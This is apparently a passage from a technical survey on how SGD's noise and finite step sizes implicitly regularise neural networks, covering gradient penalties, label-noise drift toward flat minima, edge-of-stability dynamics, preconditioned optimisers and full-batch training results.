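Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) compared several proposed mechanisms in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and of 5,120, then added different penalties to the large-batch runs. To compute the penalties, they split each large batch into micro-batches of 128. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

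The first penalty was the mean squared gradient of the micro-batches, as in Smith and colleagues' formula. The second was the same quantity with labels drawn from the model's predictions, which estimates the trace of the Fisher matrix. The other two penalised the derivatives of the network's outputs without using the loss. One weighted the classes equally and the other weighted them randomly.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN (house numbers) |
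|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Large batch | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| Large batch, gradient penalty | 91.98% | 70.22% | 37.78% | 92.77% |
| Large batch, Fisher penalty | 91.79% | 71.19% | 40.25% | 93.72% |
| Large batch, output penalty, equal weights | 90.41% | 65.95% | 22.86% | 91.76% |
| Large batch, output penalty, random weights | 90.46% | 66.41% | 26.07% | 92.08% |

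The gradient penalty closed between 72% and 85% of the gap, depending on the dataset. The Fisher penalty closed the whole gap on every dataset except CIFAR-10. The output penalties helped a little on two datasets and hurt on the others. On CIFAR-100, the gradient and Fisher penalties also helped when Novack and colleagues added momentum, weight decay and a decaying learning rate.

Varying the micro-batch size tests the theory more sharply, because the variance term should shrink as micro-batches grow. With micro-batches of 2,560 on CIFAR-100, the gradient penalty reached 64.23% and the Fisher penalty 65.44%, both below large-batch training with no penalty. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from variation between the gradients of small groups of examples rather than from a small full gradient. The Tiny ImageNet results fit the theory less well, since the Fisher penalty still reached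 37.71% there.

The tuned coefficients for the gradient penalty agree only loosely with the theory. For the small-batch ResNet-18, with η = 0.1, the predicted coefficient is 0.025 and the tuned value was 0.01. For a VGG network without batch normalisation, the prediction is 0.0375 but the tuned value was 0.5.

Other interventions can nearly close the gap without imitating small-batch gradients. Novack and colleagues kept the direction of the large-batch gradient but rescaled it to the length of a micro-batch gradient. With this change, ResNet-18 reached 92.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the small-batch score, but only 68.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.21% for small batches. They warn against generalising from CIFAR-10 alone, which is also a reason to be cautious about the explicit-penalty tests by Barrett and Dherin and by Smith and colleagues.

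### A gradient penalty for second-order methods

Preconditioning changes the hidden penalty. If P is fixed, the same Taylor expansion shows that full-batch steps follow the preconditioned flow of

L + (η/4)∇LᵀP∇L.

For a quadratic loss whose minimum is zero, the gradient descent penalty along a direction with curvature h is ηh/2 times that direction's share of the loss, so the penalty is proportionally larger in steep directions. For Newton's method, with P = H⁻¹, the penalty is η/2 times the loss in every direction, so it only rescales the loss. In a network, P changes during training, which adds further terms. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives these for Adam and RMSProp. The quadratic case is still a reason to try adding an ordinary gradient penalty back to a second-order method.

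Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, did so in two ways. Their method RENG adds the gradient norm to the objective and differentiates through it. RING avoids that cost by changing the natural-gradient step to

−(F + ρ‖g‖²I)⁻¹∇L,

where F is the Fisher matrix, g is a gradient and ρ sets the strength. This is damping that grows with the gradient, so the step is closest to gradient descent when gradients are large.

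RING is therefore only loosely related to the hidden penalty, since it limits the step without adding an H∇L term. Its definition also has a problem, because Dash and colleagues average g over labels drawn from the model's predictions, and that average is always zero. The version they ran instead sets the damping from the size of K-FAC's two factors, so it is best understood as K-FAC with a different damping rule.

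They tested the methods only on fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model. They used a vision transformer on five image datasets and the language model RoBERTa-base on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In both cases they trained only small additions to the original weights. Their natural-gradient baseline was K-FAC with ordinary damping. These are some of the scores, averaged over five runs:

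| Task | AdamW | K-FAC | RING | RENG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 71.8 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 62.0 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 91.5 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 90.1 |

RING beat K-FAC on all eight language tasks, though their MNLI scores, both above 97%, are implausibly high for this model. K-FAC beat RING on four of the five image datasets and RENG on three.

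If a second-order method generalises badly only because it lacks SGD's hidden penalty, adding that penalty should fix the problem while still using curvature. The language results are consistent with this, and RENG's results are more relevant because RENG penalises the gradient itself. On STS-B and CoLA, K-FAC scored well below AdamW, while RENG scored slightly above AdamW.

But the experiments don't show that a missing penalty caused the deficit. The damping also differed between the methods, and Wadia and colleagues had found that damping alone can improve generalisation. Every run used minibatches, so noise was always present. Fine-tuning also starts from weights that already encode useful features, so it is a weak test of which perfect fit an optimiser reaches from a random start. A more direct test would be to train a network from scratch using full-batch K-FAC, with and without the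 gradient penalty, keeping the damping fixed and comparing test results at equal training loss. A later section describes an existing full-batch recipe for plain gradient descent that includes this penalty.

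## Small models in which noise selects flatter solutions

The modified loss in the previous section describes SGD only approximately, but in the uv model from the opening section we can calculate exactly how finite steps and noise affect which minimum training reaches. The model's loss is ½(uv − 1)², and every point on the curve uv = 1 is a minimum with sharpness u² + v².

### Minima too sharp to hold gradient descent

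At a small distance x from a minimum, in a direction with curvature h, the slope is hx. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If ηh is above 2, each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if η times the largest curvature there is below 2.

With η = 0.6, a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is below 3.33. At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2, and each step multiplies a small error by −0.2. At (2, 0.5) it is 4.25, and each step multiplies the error by −1.55. Without any noise, a run that starts at (2, 0.51) swings across the curve for about a dozen steps and then converges to a flatter minimum near (1.42, 0.70), where the sharpness is 2.5.

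Wu, Ma and E tested this limit in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018). They used full-batch gradient descent to fit 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images with a network of 898,510 weights. With learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the final sharpness averaged 19.6, 3.9 and 1.9, against limits of 20, 4 and 2. Gradient descent usually stopped near the limit even though flatter minima existed.

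SGD has a stricter condition, because the curvature can differ between examples. Suppose that in some direction the single-example curvatures have mean a and standard deviation s. With one random example per step, SGD multiplies the mean squared distance from the minimum by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²,

which must not exceed 1. Batches of B examples divide the second term by about B when the training set is much larger, so s can be at most about √B/η.

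Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two minima that both have an average curvature of 2. Both training examples have curvature 2 at the first minimum, while at the second the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, so s = 1.8. Their text gives half these curvatures, but its value of s is right. With η = 0.7, gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from either minimum by −0.4 at each step, so it can settle at either one. At the second minimum, SGD multiplies the displacement by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it uses, and the mean squared displacement grows by 75% per step. SGD therefore leaves the second minimum and settles at the first.

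This condition also favours flatness in the uv model. Suppose the model predicts uvx, the label is x, and the two training inputs have squares of 0.2 and 1.8. At any minimum, s is then 0.8 times the sharpness, and SGD with η = 0.6 needs a sharpness below 2.03. That rules out (1.42, 0.70), where gradient descent settled, but narrowly permits (1, 1). Wu and colleagues found that s and sharpness were also roughly proportional in trained networks, although their theory doesn't require it. This proportionality may explain why smaller batches gave them flatter minima.

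They also started SGD from a gradient descent solution with s = 45.2. With η = 0.1, the limit on s is about 10 for batches of one example and 20 for batches of four. As predicted, SGD left the solution in both cases. Leaving this unstable minimum raised test accuracy only slightly, from 80.04% to 80.73% with batches of one and 80.40% with batches of four. The analysis applies to squared error but not directly to cross-entropy, whose curvature vanishes as the fit becomes perfect.

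Preconditioning can remove the limit on sharpness. With full batches and damping λ, a Gauss–Newton step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh/(h + λ). Since h/(h + λ) is always below 1, every minimum is stable for any η below 2, however sharp the minimum is. A second-order method can therefore converge to minima where gradient descent would be unstable.

### How label noise flattens the solution

Stability only determines where training can stop, but noise can move the weights towards flatter minima among the stable ones. As noted in the previous section, each gradient descent step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r = uv − 1 is the residual. At a minimum, the sharpness is √((u² − v²)² + 4), so a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum.

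*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) analyses this model with vectors in place of u and v. When ηr is small, the imbalance is multiplied by about exp(−η² Σr²) over the whole run, where the sum is over all steps. Slower convergence therefore produces a flatter solution. The imbalance stops shrinking once the residual reaches zero, usually well before the imbalance has disappeared.

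Label noise keeps the residual from settling at zero. If the target at each step is 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of 1, the residual is +1 or −1 even when uv = 1. With η = 0.1, each step then removes 1% of the imbalance, which halves in about 69 steps. The true figure is slightly lower, because the noise also moves uv and so raises the average of r². Starting from (2, 0.5), the imbalance falls from 3.75 to about 0.23 in 276 steps, and the sharpness of the nearest minimum falls from 4.25 to 2.01. Noise with no preferred direction can produce this steady drift because the drift depends on r². With η = 0.01, each halving would take about 6,900 steps.

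*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) shows that persistent label noise makes the balanced solution attracting at learning rates where it is stable. Large steps can keep the residual from settling even without noise. Above η = 1, no minimum of the uv model is stable, because even the flattest has a sharpness of 2. Hofmann shows that balanced weights then alternate between two values, in a cycle that is stable up to η = 1.236. At η = 1.1, both weights alternate between 0.81 and 1.12, and any small imbalance shrinks by 7% and 14% on alternate steps.

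Ordinary minibatch noise can't sustain this drift once the model fits the data exactly, because every example's gradient is then zero. Beneventano and Woodworth point out that the drift also wouldn't improve predictions here, because every minimum of this model computes the same function.

A second-order method would also change the drift. An undamped Gauss–Newton step divides the changes in u and v by u² + v², so it multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r²/(u² + v²)². With η = 0.5 and residuals of ±1, each step removes 6% of the imbalance near (1, 1) and 1.4% near (2, 0.5). The imbalance therefore shrinks at the slowest proportional rate where the minimum is sharpest, whereas under gradient descent that rate depends only on η and r.

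### The same drift in larger networks

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, give a simple derivation of the drift for a general valley. Suppose the valley runs along y and the loss is ½g(y)x², where x is the distance from its floor. The floor is level, so without noise nothing moves the weights along it. Noise of strength T keeps x fluctuating with variance T/g. The slope in y is ½g′(y)x², which averages ½Tg′/g, so gradient steps move y towards smaller g, where the valley is wider. (Their equation omits the factor of ½.)

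They looked for this effect in Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Low-loss paths joined pairs of separately trained networks, but the curvature was higher in the middle of each path than at its ends. When they restricted SGD to a path, the weights moved to the nearer end, which was flatter, even when the loss rose slightly on the way. They moved faster with smaller batches or larger learning rates. Ordinary minibatch noise was enough because cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, so its gradients don't vanish completely. This is direct evidence that noise can push a real network towards flatter regions, but not that the flatter networks predict better.

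For label noise, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general result for squared error. A perfect fit attracts SGD with label noise only if no nearby perfect fit has a smaller value of

the average over training examples of ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the uv model ∇f is (v, u), so this quantity is u² + v².

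In some models, lowering the penalty also changes the learned function. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, using a model UUᵀ that could represent much higher ranks. In this model, the penalty is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U, which equals the sum of the singular values of UUᵀ, so a low penalty favours low rank. SGD soon fitted the measurements with or without label noise. The test error stayed high without label noise but slowly fell to zero with it, so the flatter solution was also the correct one.

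Another experiment fitted a two-layer ReLU network to 12 points with one-dimensional inputs. Without label noise, the curve between the points varied with the starting weights. With label noise, ten different sets of starting weights all led to simple curves made of straight segments. The effect needs both layers to be trainable. If only the output layer is trained, ∇f doesn't depend on the trained weights, and every perfect fit is equally flat, as in linear regression.

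Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis from the neighbourhood of a single fit to a long training run. They proved that SGD with label noise of variance σ² gets close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B and

R = −(1/2η) × the sum of ln(1 − ηhᵢ/2) over the Hessian's eigenvalues hᵢ.

For small η, R is a quarter of the Hessian's trace, and in the uv model it gives the same 1% shrinkage per step as before. At larger η, R penalises the largest eigenvalues disproportionately. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 2 adds 0.53 to R, while an eigenvalue of 19 adds 15, about three times the 4.75 it would add under the small-η formula. R grows without bound as η times the largest eigenvalue approaches 2, the stability limit for gradient descent.

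To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from two sets of weights that already fitted the training data perfectly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from a network that had first memorised random labels, and had a test accuracy of 48%. They then continued with SGD, flipping labels with probability 0.2. Accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from random weights when training started from the first set, and to within 1% of that level when it started from the second. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose.

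This is strong evidence that noise can move a network from a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalises poorly to one that generalises much better. It doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement, because label noise may have changed other properties of the network. The comparison run reached the same accuracy without label noise, so a network that starts from random weights doesn't need it. Damian and colleagues note that SGD with other kinds of noise need not minimise any fixed penalty, and give an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

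*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes how SGD moves along a set of connected minima for any noise covariance, in the limit of very small learning rates. The weights fluctuate quickly across the valley but drift along it by only about η² per step. A substantial change therefore takes about 1/η² steps, so the solution can keep changing long after the loss reaches zero. The uv model showed the same scaling, since a tenfold smaller learning rate made each halving take 100 times as long.

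### When the drift changes predictions

Diagonal linear networks are the simplest case in which this drift affects predictions. They compute the same functions as linear regression, but each regression weight β is written as w₊² − w₋², with w₊ and w₋ both starting at α. Setting u = w₊ + w₋ and v = w₊ − w₋ gives β = uv, with imbalance u² − v² = 4w₊w₋. The network is therefore a set of uv models, each with a starting imbalance of 4α², that must jointly fit the training data.

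When there are more weights than examples, α affects which perfect fit full-batch training reaches. With very small steps, a large α leads to the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. A small α leads close to the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse (most weights are near zero). In the opening section's example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, these two fits are (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), and they predict 1 and 0 on the new input (1, 0).

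An SGD step with residual r and feature value x multiplies w₊w₋ by 1 − η²r²x², so it has the same effect as a smaller α. Full-batch steps shrink the product less, because the contributions of different examples partly cancel before squaring. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved the resulting advantage for a continuous-time model of SGD with ordinary minibatch noise. If the learning rate is small enough, training very probably reaches the perfect fit that noise-free training would reach from the smaller starting value

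α × exp(−2ηm × the integral of the loss over training),

where m is the mean square of the feature. With η = 0.1, m = 1 and a loss integral of 10, the effective α is 7.4 times smaller. The noise vanishes once the fit is perfect, but by then it has already changed which fit training reaches. As in the uv model, slower convergence strengthens the effect.

Pesme and colleagues tested this on 40 examples with 100 features, of which only five affected the labels. SGD had a lower validation error than gradient descent at every starting scale they tried. When they calculated the effective α from an SGD run and started gradient descent at that scale, it ended close to the SGD solution, which is good evidence that the mechanism is right. Adding label noise further strengthened the preference for sparse solutions.

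Label noise can also reduce the data needed. Li and colleagues proved that if only κ of d features matter, SGD with label noise can learn this kind of model from about κ ln d examples, however large the initial weights are. Gradient descent in the lazy regime needs a number of examples proportional to d. Ignoring constants, for κ = 5 and d = 10,000, that is about 46 examples compared with 10,000.

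The benefit depends on the true rule being sparse. If the true weights in the two-weight example are (1, 2), the sparser solution predicts worse. Very large starting weights should also remove the advantage of ordinary minibatch noise, because Pesme and colleagues expect SGD and gradient descent to reach the same solution in that lazy regime.

### Choosing between valleys before training freezes

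These models describe movement within one valley, but a network's loss surface may have many. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when SGD settles into one. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD and switched copies to full-batch gradient descent at different times. Without noise, each copy descended within the valley it was in at the switch.

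Copies that switched later ended in flatter regions with lower test loss. Copies that switched after a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all made similar errors on the test images. Across many combinations of learning rate η and batch size B, freezing came later when η/B was larger, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by η. Runs with larger η/B also ended in flatter minima. Average test accuracy varied little with η/B, though the best accuracy among 20 runs tended to improve as η/B increased.

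They explain the pattern with a model of two equally deep valleys that differ in flatness. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the flatter valley has less noise and the weights are less likely to leave it. As training continues, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them grows until the weights stop crossing it.

At any fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley, because it makes leaving either one easier. But it also delays freezing to a stage when the preference is stronger. The delay has the larger effect, so stronger noise favours the flatter valley overall. If one valley is twice as flat as the other, their approximate formula implies that quadrupling the noise strength doubles the odds of ending in the flatter one. Unlike the condition Wu and colleagues derived, this mechanism applies even when every minimum is stable.

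The MNIST experiment supports the claim that SGD settles into one valley partway through training, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase in flatness came from rescaling between ReLU layers, which doesn't change the function the network computes. Test loss also rose late in training while accuracy stayed level, because the networks' predictions became more confident.

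### Uneven label noise can favour sharp minima

In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion using an exactly solvable model, a deep linear network with several outputs, trained on labels containing noise that it can't fit. Starting from the modified loss for SGD, they calculate which minimum has the smallest mean squared gradient over single examples. This minimum is also the flattest if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily sharp.

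Consider a two-layer network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has to copy each input to the matching output. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and 10 on the second. Two of the possible solutions are:

| Solution | Mean squared gradient | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Flattest minimum | 404 | 8 |
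| Minimum with the smallest gradients | 313 | 18.7 |

The difference arises because the outputs share a hidden layer. The first hidden unit carries the first input and also connects to the second output, with a weight of zero. The gradient of that weight is the second output's noisy error multiplied by the hidden unit's activation. Making the activation smaller reduces the noise in this gradient, but the weight from the hidden unit to the first output must then grow to keep the prediction the same. This unbalances the two layers and raises the sharpness. With noise levels of 1 and 100, the trace would be about 146.

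Xu and colleagues also found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including a transformer. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, so minibatch noise had caused it. They suggest that noise may be similarly uneven in language models, since some words are much easier to predict than others.

The two 2026 accounts make different assumptions about the noise covariance. Yang and colleagues assume it is proportional to the Hessian, so flatter regions always have less noise. They report that any relationship in which noise increases with curvature gives similar results. Xu and colleagues derive the covariance from the label noise on each output. The two assumptions agree at the minima when that noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs, because the covariance is then proportional to the Hessian,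 but when it is uneven, a sharper minimum can have less gradient noise, as in the table. Earlier theory of label noise largely avoided this problem because it considered networks with one output.

Xu and colleagues' theory covers only small learning rates, and they acknowledge that larger ones might suppress the sharpening. The stability condition is a reason to expect this, since gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η. Their linear networks, like the uv model, compute the same function at every minimum, so neither flattening nor sharpening changes their predictions.

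## Full-batch training that matches SGD

Minibatch noise can move a network towards solutions that generalise better, but a network might reach equally good solutions without it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by trying to match SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, however much computation it took.

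### Closing a gap of 20 points

Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained by SGD for 300 epochs with batches of 128, momentum, weight decay and randomly flipped and cropped images. They then switched to full batches with the same settings. They still computed batch normalisation over blocks of 128 images, but fixed the blocks so that they added no randomness. Accuracy fell from 95.70% to 75.42%. They closed the gap in stages:

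1. They trained for 3,000 steps instead of 300, raising the learning rate slowly to 0.4 and then lowering it to about 0.1.
2. They clipped the gradient to a length of at most 0.25.
3. They added the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD to the loss, computing it over the fixed blocks. They also doubled the learning rate.
4. They computed the penalty over blocks of 32 images instead of 128.

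| Training | Steps | Final training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Longer training | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| With clipping too | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| With penalty and doubled learning rate too | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
| With penalty over blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

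Most of the original gap came from poor optimisation. Longer training and clipping recovered 18.4 of the 20.3 points, and by then the training loss matched SGD's, so the remaining 1.85 points are a difference in generalisation. The penalty and higher learning rate together closed almost all of it. The higher learning rate helped only in combination with the penalty, since doubling it alone slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%.

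Adding the same penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only to 95.81%, an increase within the variation between runs. The theory predicts this if SGD already contains the penalty.

With no further tuning, full-batch training with the same recipe beat SGD by 0.3 to 0.4 points on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, it needed looser clipping and finished half a point behind SGD.

Randomly flipping and cropping the images also makes the gradient noisy, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the comparison without this randomness. On the original 50,000 images, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%. SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with a doubled learning rate. They then generated ten altered copies of every image before training and kept them fixed. On this larger dataset, full-batch training reached 95.11% in a single run and SGD reached 95.20%, so the altered images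 helped by adding data rather than randomness.

### Does this refute the noise account?

These experiments show that a network can generalise well without random minibatches, at least on CIFAR-10. They are still consistent with the claim that minibatch noise regularises, because the penalty that replaced the noise measures how much gradients differ between blocks, and those differences also cause the noise.

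Another of their tests supports this reading. SGD still reached 95.25% when it used the same batches in the same order every epoch. Most of the small drop in accuracy came from batch normalisation, since replacing it with a method that doesn't depend on the batch cut the gap between fixed and shuffled batches to 0.1 points. Separate steps on different batches therefore seem to matter more than random sampling, as the hidden-penalty theory implies. Simple artificial noise was a poor substitute, as full-batch training with SGD's settings scored 61.41% with additive noise and 79.25% with multiplicative noise.

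However, the penalty's coefficient peaked at 0.2, whereas SGD's learning rate implies 0.025, but the penalty acted for far fewer steps. The result is also harder to reconcile with theories that require noise to move the weights from one valley to another, because the full-batch runs had no such noise.

The recipe is impractical outside research because it needed ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, and its penalty required a second gradient computation for every block. Geiping and colleagues used no second-order method, so their results concern the effect of noise, not preconditioning. Still, the results suggest that a full-batch second-order method that generalises badly may need better-tuned optimisation and an explicit penalty rather than noise.

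### How gradient descent limits its own curvature

Full-batch gradient descent has another source of regularisation, because it can settle only at minima whose sharpness (here the Hessian's largest eigenvalue) is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that this limit affects most of training, not just its end.

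*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose almost continuously. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, it rose to about 200, which is 2/η, and the weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillations grew until the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 while the loss continued to fall unevenly. The paper calls this regime the edge of stability and reports it in many networks, including a transformer trained on text.

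In another run, the learning rate was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit, so the larger learning rate had been holding it down.

The sharpness of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with nearly continuous steps rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009, and more than 16,000 steps, to keep sharpness under the limit throughout training. With η = 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, it finished in 329 steps.

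Cohen and colleagues do not claim that lower sharpness improves generalisation. They found that sharpness rises less in wider networks and, with cross-entropy loss, usually drops late in training. SGD has no equally precise limit on sharpness.

### The average path

A small example shows why the swings reduce sharpness instead of making training diverge. Suppose the loss is ½yx² − 0.02y, and η = 0.1. This loss has a valley along x = 0, where the sharpness is y. The valley floor slopes down towards larger y, so gradient descent increases y until it passes the stability limit of 20. Any small displacement in x then swings from side to side and grows.

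Each step changes y by 0.002 − 0.05x². The first term comes from the slope of the valley floor, and the second pushes y back towards flatter regions. They balance when x² averages 0.04. The earlier model of a noisy valley has the same push, but here large steps cause the movement across the valley instead of noise.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a prediction of the whole training path. If S is the sharpness and σ² is the mean squared size of the swings, the average gradient is approximately

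∇L + ½σ²∇S.

The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², they used the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the penalty exactly cancel the rise:

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖².

In the example, the y components of ∇S and ∇L are 1 and −0.02, so σ² = 0.04, as before. In a network with many parameters, the penalty removes only the part of the gradient that would increase sharpness, and the loss keeps falling in other directions. When several eigenvalues reach the limit, the same approach keeps them all there.

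The resulting smooth path, called a central flow, stayed close to gradient descent's actual path in six kinds of small network. The earlier penalty on the squared gradient norm slightly improved predictions of that path while training was stable but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

The derivation of central flows is informal and covers neither minibatches nor momentum. The flows are less accurate for large learning rates, cross-entropy loss and ReLU networks. Cohen and colleagues chose not to study generalisation.

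The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the curvature limit is not always enough to match SGD's generalisation. Geiping's clipped run without the penalty used a peak learning rate four times SGD's but still generalised worse at the same training loss. Clipping weakens this evidence because it shortens steps when gradients are large, which loosens the limit.

### What a preconditioner limits instead

With a fixed preconditioner P, the stability limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of PH rather than of the Hessian H. For example, if H is diagonal with entries 1,000 and 1, and η = 0.1, gradient descent is unstable because 1,000 exceeds the limit of 2/η = 20. If P is diagonal with entries 1/1,000 and 1, both eigenvalues of PH are 1, and training is stable. The earlier Gauss–Newton step, which could settle at a minimum of any sharpness, is a special case of preconditioning.

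Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, confirmed that the preconditioned limit holds for Adam. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the limit is 38/η instead of 2/η. When they trained a network with Adam's preconditioner frozen, the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stopped, and the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising too. When the preconditioner was updated as usual, the preconditioned sharpness again stopped at 38/η, but the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. Adam could keep moving into sharper regions because it shortened its steps in the sharp directions.

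These runs used full batches, so Adam can reach sharper regions than gradient descent without any difference in noise. This supports the claim that preconditioning changes the solution. Adam can therefore lack gradient descent's bias toward flatter regions, but the runs don't establish that its solutions predict worse.

Adaptive methods still tend somewhat towards flatter regions. The central-flow analysis by Cohen and colleagues covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp's oscillations increase the measured gradients, which shortens the steps, but they also penalise curvature directly. When the researchers removed this penalty from the flow, training slowed because it entered sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps. A larger learning rate strengthens the penalty.

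The same analysis shows that RMSProp, a first-order method, adapts to the Hessian H without computing second derivatives. At the edge of stability and with a large learning rate, it settles on step sizes whose harmonic mean across parameters is nearly the largest that keeps training stable. RMSProp can choose only a diagonal preconditioner. If it could choose a full matrix, and H had no negative eigenvalues, the same rule would give Newton's direction.

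For Muon, the limit depends on how researchers measure curvature. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines sharpness relative to the norm used to measure an optimiser's steps. In its experiments, which included spectral gradient descent, whose normalised form is Muon without momentum, this generalised sharpness rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η.

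In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived a preconditioner for Muon and applied the kind of limit that holds for Adam. On CIFAR-10, Muon remained stable above that limit, so the rule for diagonal preconditioners such as Adam's doesn't carry over to it. Among runs of the same optimiser, including Muon, sharper solutions tended to have larger generalisation gaps. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, so sharpness accounted for about 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap, but they don't show that sharpness causes the gap.

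### Choosing the step size to reach flat minima

If swings across a valley move the weights towards flatter regions, an optimiser could produce them deliberately. In November 2026, Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*, proposed setting the learning rate at each step to

η = 4e^(−κL) × L/‖∇L‖²,

where κ is a constant chosen by the user, and the lowest possible loss is zero. For a valley with loss ½hx², the slope is hx, so L/‖∇L‖² is 1/(2h). Multiplying by 4 gives 2/h, exactly the stability limit. With κ = 0, each step would therefore carry x to −x, the same distance from the floor on the other side. A positive κ makes the step slightly shorter, so the swings gradually shrink.

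The rule works well in the uv model. From (2, 1), with κ = 0, the learning rate is 0.4 and the first step moves the weights to (1.6, 0.2), reducing the imbalance u² − v² from 3 to 2.52. Over 100 steps, runs with a positive κ moved towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum, whereas with κ = 0 the weights ended up alternating around it.

The drift towards flatter minima is proportional to the squared distance from the floor, so it stops early if the swings die out too quickly. Caporali and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses and a start close enough to the minima, this distance shrinks like 1/√k after k steps. The drift per step therefore shrinks like 1/k, slowly enough for the total drift to be substantial. Under further assumptions, training converges to a perfect fit that is flatter than those nearby, though not necessarily the flattest.

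Their tests on language models show that a flatter solution need not be a better one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 for 400 steps, starting from a sharpness of 1,475:

| Optimiser | Final sharpness | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 486 | 3.18 |
| New rule, κ = 1, movement per step capped at 0.1 | 27 | 3.28 |
| New rule, κ = 0.5, movement per step capped at 0.3 | 110 | 3.57 |

The best version of the rule made the network 18 times flatter than AdamW did but slightly worse at predicting new text. With the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, 500 steps of the rule followed by 2,500 steps of Adam also gave a flatter network than Adam alone, but its test perplexity was about 1% higher. The networks weren't compared at equal training loss, so slower optimisation may explain the worse predictions.

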